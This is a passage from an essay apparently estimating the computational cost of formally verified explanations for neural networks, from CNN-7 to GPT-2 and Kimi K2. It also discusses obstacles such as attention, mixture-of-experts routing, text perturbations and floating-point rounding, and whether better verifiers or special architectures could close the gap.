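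### An order-of-magnitude estimate

CNN-7 is the natural starting point for an extrapolation. Under the verifier-relative definition, an explanation of one CIFAR-10 image took 6,533 seconds on average on a single GPU, or 6.4 seconds for each of the 1,024 pixels. Suppose that the time per feature depends only on the number of parameters:

total time = 6.4 seconds × (parameters / 17.2 million)ᵏ × number of features.

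The time per feature grows linearly with the network's size if k = 1 and quadratically if k = 2. Quadratic growth is plausible because the verifier must bound the input to every activation before it starts splitting. If each bound takes a separate pass through the network, the work grows with both the number of activations and the time each pass takes.

| Model | Parameters | Features | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
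|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 (measured) | 17.2 million | 1,024 pixels | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 100 tokens | 1.3 hours | 9 hours |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 50,176 pixels | 30 days | 240 days |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,000 tokens | 12 years | 680,000 years |

Scaling linearly with the number of ReLUs instead of parameters gives about 220 days for VGG-16, close to the quadratic figure in the table.

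Some of these times look manageable. The linear estimate for Kimi K2 would fall to less than five days if the work could be divided perfectly among 1,000 GPUs. The number of features is not the main obstacle for language models either, since a prompt usually has far fewer tokens than an image has pixels.

The estimate assumes that the number of case splits per query grows only in line with network size, but solving time can grow exponentially in the worst case. If each additional split doubles the number of cases, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more splits in the same time.

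The results for CNN-7 don't show this growth because the verifier stopped each query after 60 seconds. On average, it left 266 of the 1,024 pixels undecided and proved only 291 irrelevant. Even if the same procedure could finish on VGG-16 in 30 days, it might leave nearly every pixel undecided.

### What the estimate leaves out

CNN-7 uses only ReLUs between its linear layers, and a ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input. Attention does not become linear this way, because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the network's input. If x and y each range from −1 to 1, for example, the tightest linear bounds on xy allow any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting both ranges in half gives four cases, and in the one where x and y lie between 0 and 1, the bounds at the midpoint allow values from 0 to 0.5, while the true product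 is 0.25. Further splits keep reducing the error but never eliminate it. The smooth activations in GPT-2 and Kimi K2 cause the same difficulty.

Kimi K2 also uses different parameters for different tokens. In all but one of its 61 layers, it sends each token to 8 of 384 groups of parameters, called experts, which allows about 10¹⁶ combinations per token and layer. Counting only the 32 billion parameters active for each token would reduce the linear estimate from 12 years to about 140 days. But freeing a token can change which experts the model selects, so a proof has to cover every selection that becomes possible.

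A longer prompt adds features to test and makes each query larger, but the formula accounts only for the added features. The model computes activations for every token, and attention compares tokens in pairs. An image with 16 patches has 256 such pairs for each attention unit, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000. Kimi K2 also has more rival predictions than CNN-7, because it chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 160,000 rather than from ten classes.

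It is also unclear what freeing a feature should mean for text. If a freed token can become any other token, the explanation may have to include almost the whole prompt. In the review "I can recommend this film", fixing "recommend" is not enough, because "can" could become "cannot". Letting only the token's vector vary within a small radius avoids this problem, but that region may contain no other token's vector, in which case the proof would not cover any real change to the text. Neither definition covers inserting or deleting words.

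It is just as unclear what should count as the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction could be that the model gives "yes" a higher score than "no". For a longer answer, requiring exactly the same text would treat a harmless rewording as a change. Requiring the same meaning would take a second model to judge meaning, and that model would also have to be encoded for the solver. Many language models also choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model reasons at length before it answers, its answer depends on thousands of earlier token predictions.

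Rounding is another problem, and it already affects small networks. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but the software that runs a network rounds its numbers. To judge counterexamples consistently, the organisers fixed the software version and allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 in borderline cases. Large language models often run at lower precision and on different kinds of hardware, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the answers that users receive.

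### Whether better tools could close the gap

There are good reasons to expect formal explanation to handle larger models. Bassan and colleagues note that verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years. The α,β-CROWN team, whose tool won the verifier competition in both 2025 and 2026, reports that one new technique can cut both problem size and running time by more than half on a type of control problem. Building a strong verifier has also become easier. A two-person team used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months.

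Some explanation methods also avoid the exponential part of verification. In FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, the computation needed to find the bounds once grows with the network's depth and number of neurons, not with the number of possible cases.

Changing the model could reduce the work even more. Bassan and colleagues' method would need only about 18 whole-model queries to explain a neural additive model with 150,528 inputs, after analyzing the small network for each input separately. If customers or regulators insisted on provable explanations, developers would have a reason to train models structured like this. A bank could also use a language model to extract facts from a loan application and let a small tree ensemble make the decision, but the guarantee would cover only the tree ensemble's decision, not the extraction.

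A sceptic would say that most of the growth so far came from weakening the guarantee, which cannot be weakened much further. A proof that allows each colour value to change by one level already gives little information about which parts of an image matter. Some tools go further, such as NNV, which came fifth in both competitions and has a method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Boumazouza and colleagues write that exact verification quickly becomes intractable for realistic networks, and that the gap between their bounds and the network's true behaviour widens with depth. Looser bounds free fewer features, so a fast method could return nearly the whole input as the explanation.

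Special architectures also have drawbacks. Additive models leave out interactions between features, but the meaning of a word or pixel depends on the ones around it. Certified training allows interactions, but so far it has produced explainable networks only for small images.

The optimistic view is more convincing for image classifiers than for language models. VGG-16 has less than 100 times as many ReLUs as CNN-7, and competition tools already accept VGG-16 as input. A local explanation of a similar network, trained to be verifiable, seems possible within a few years, though probably with many undecided pixels. For a frontier language model, researchers would first have to agree on what the explanation should guarantee, so faster verifiers would not be enough.
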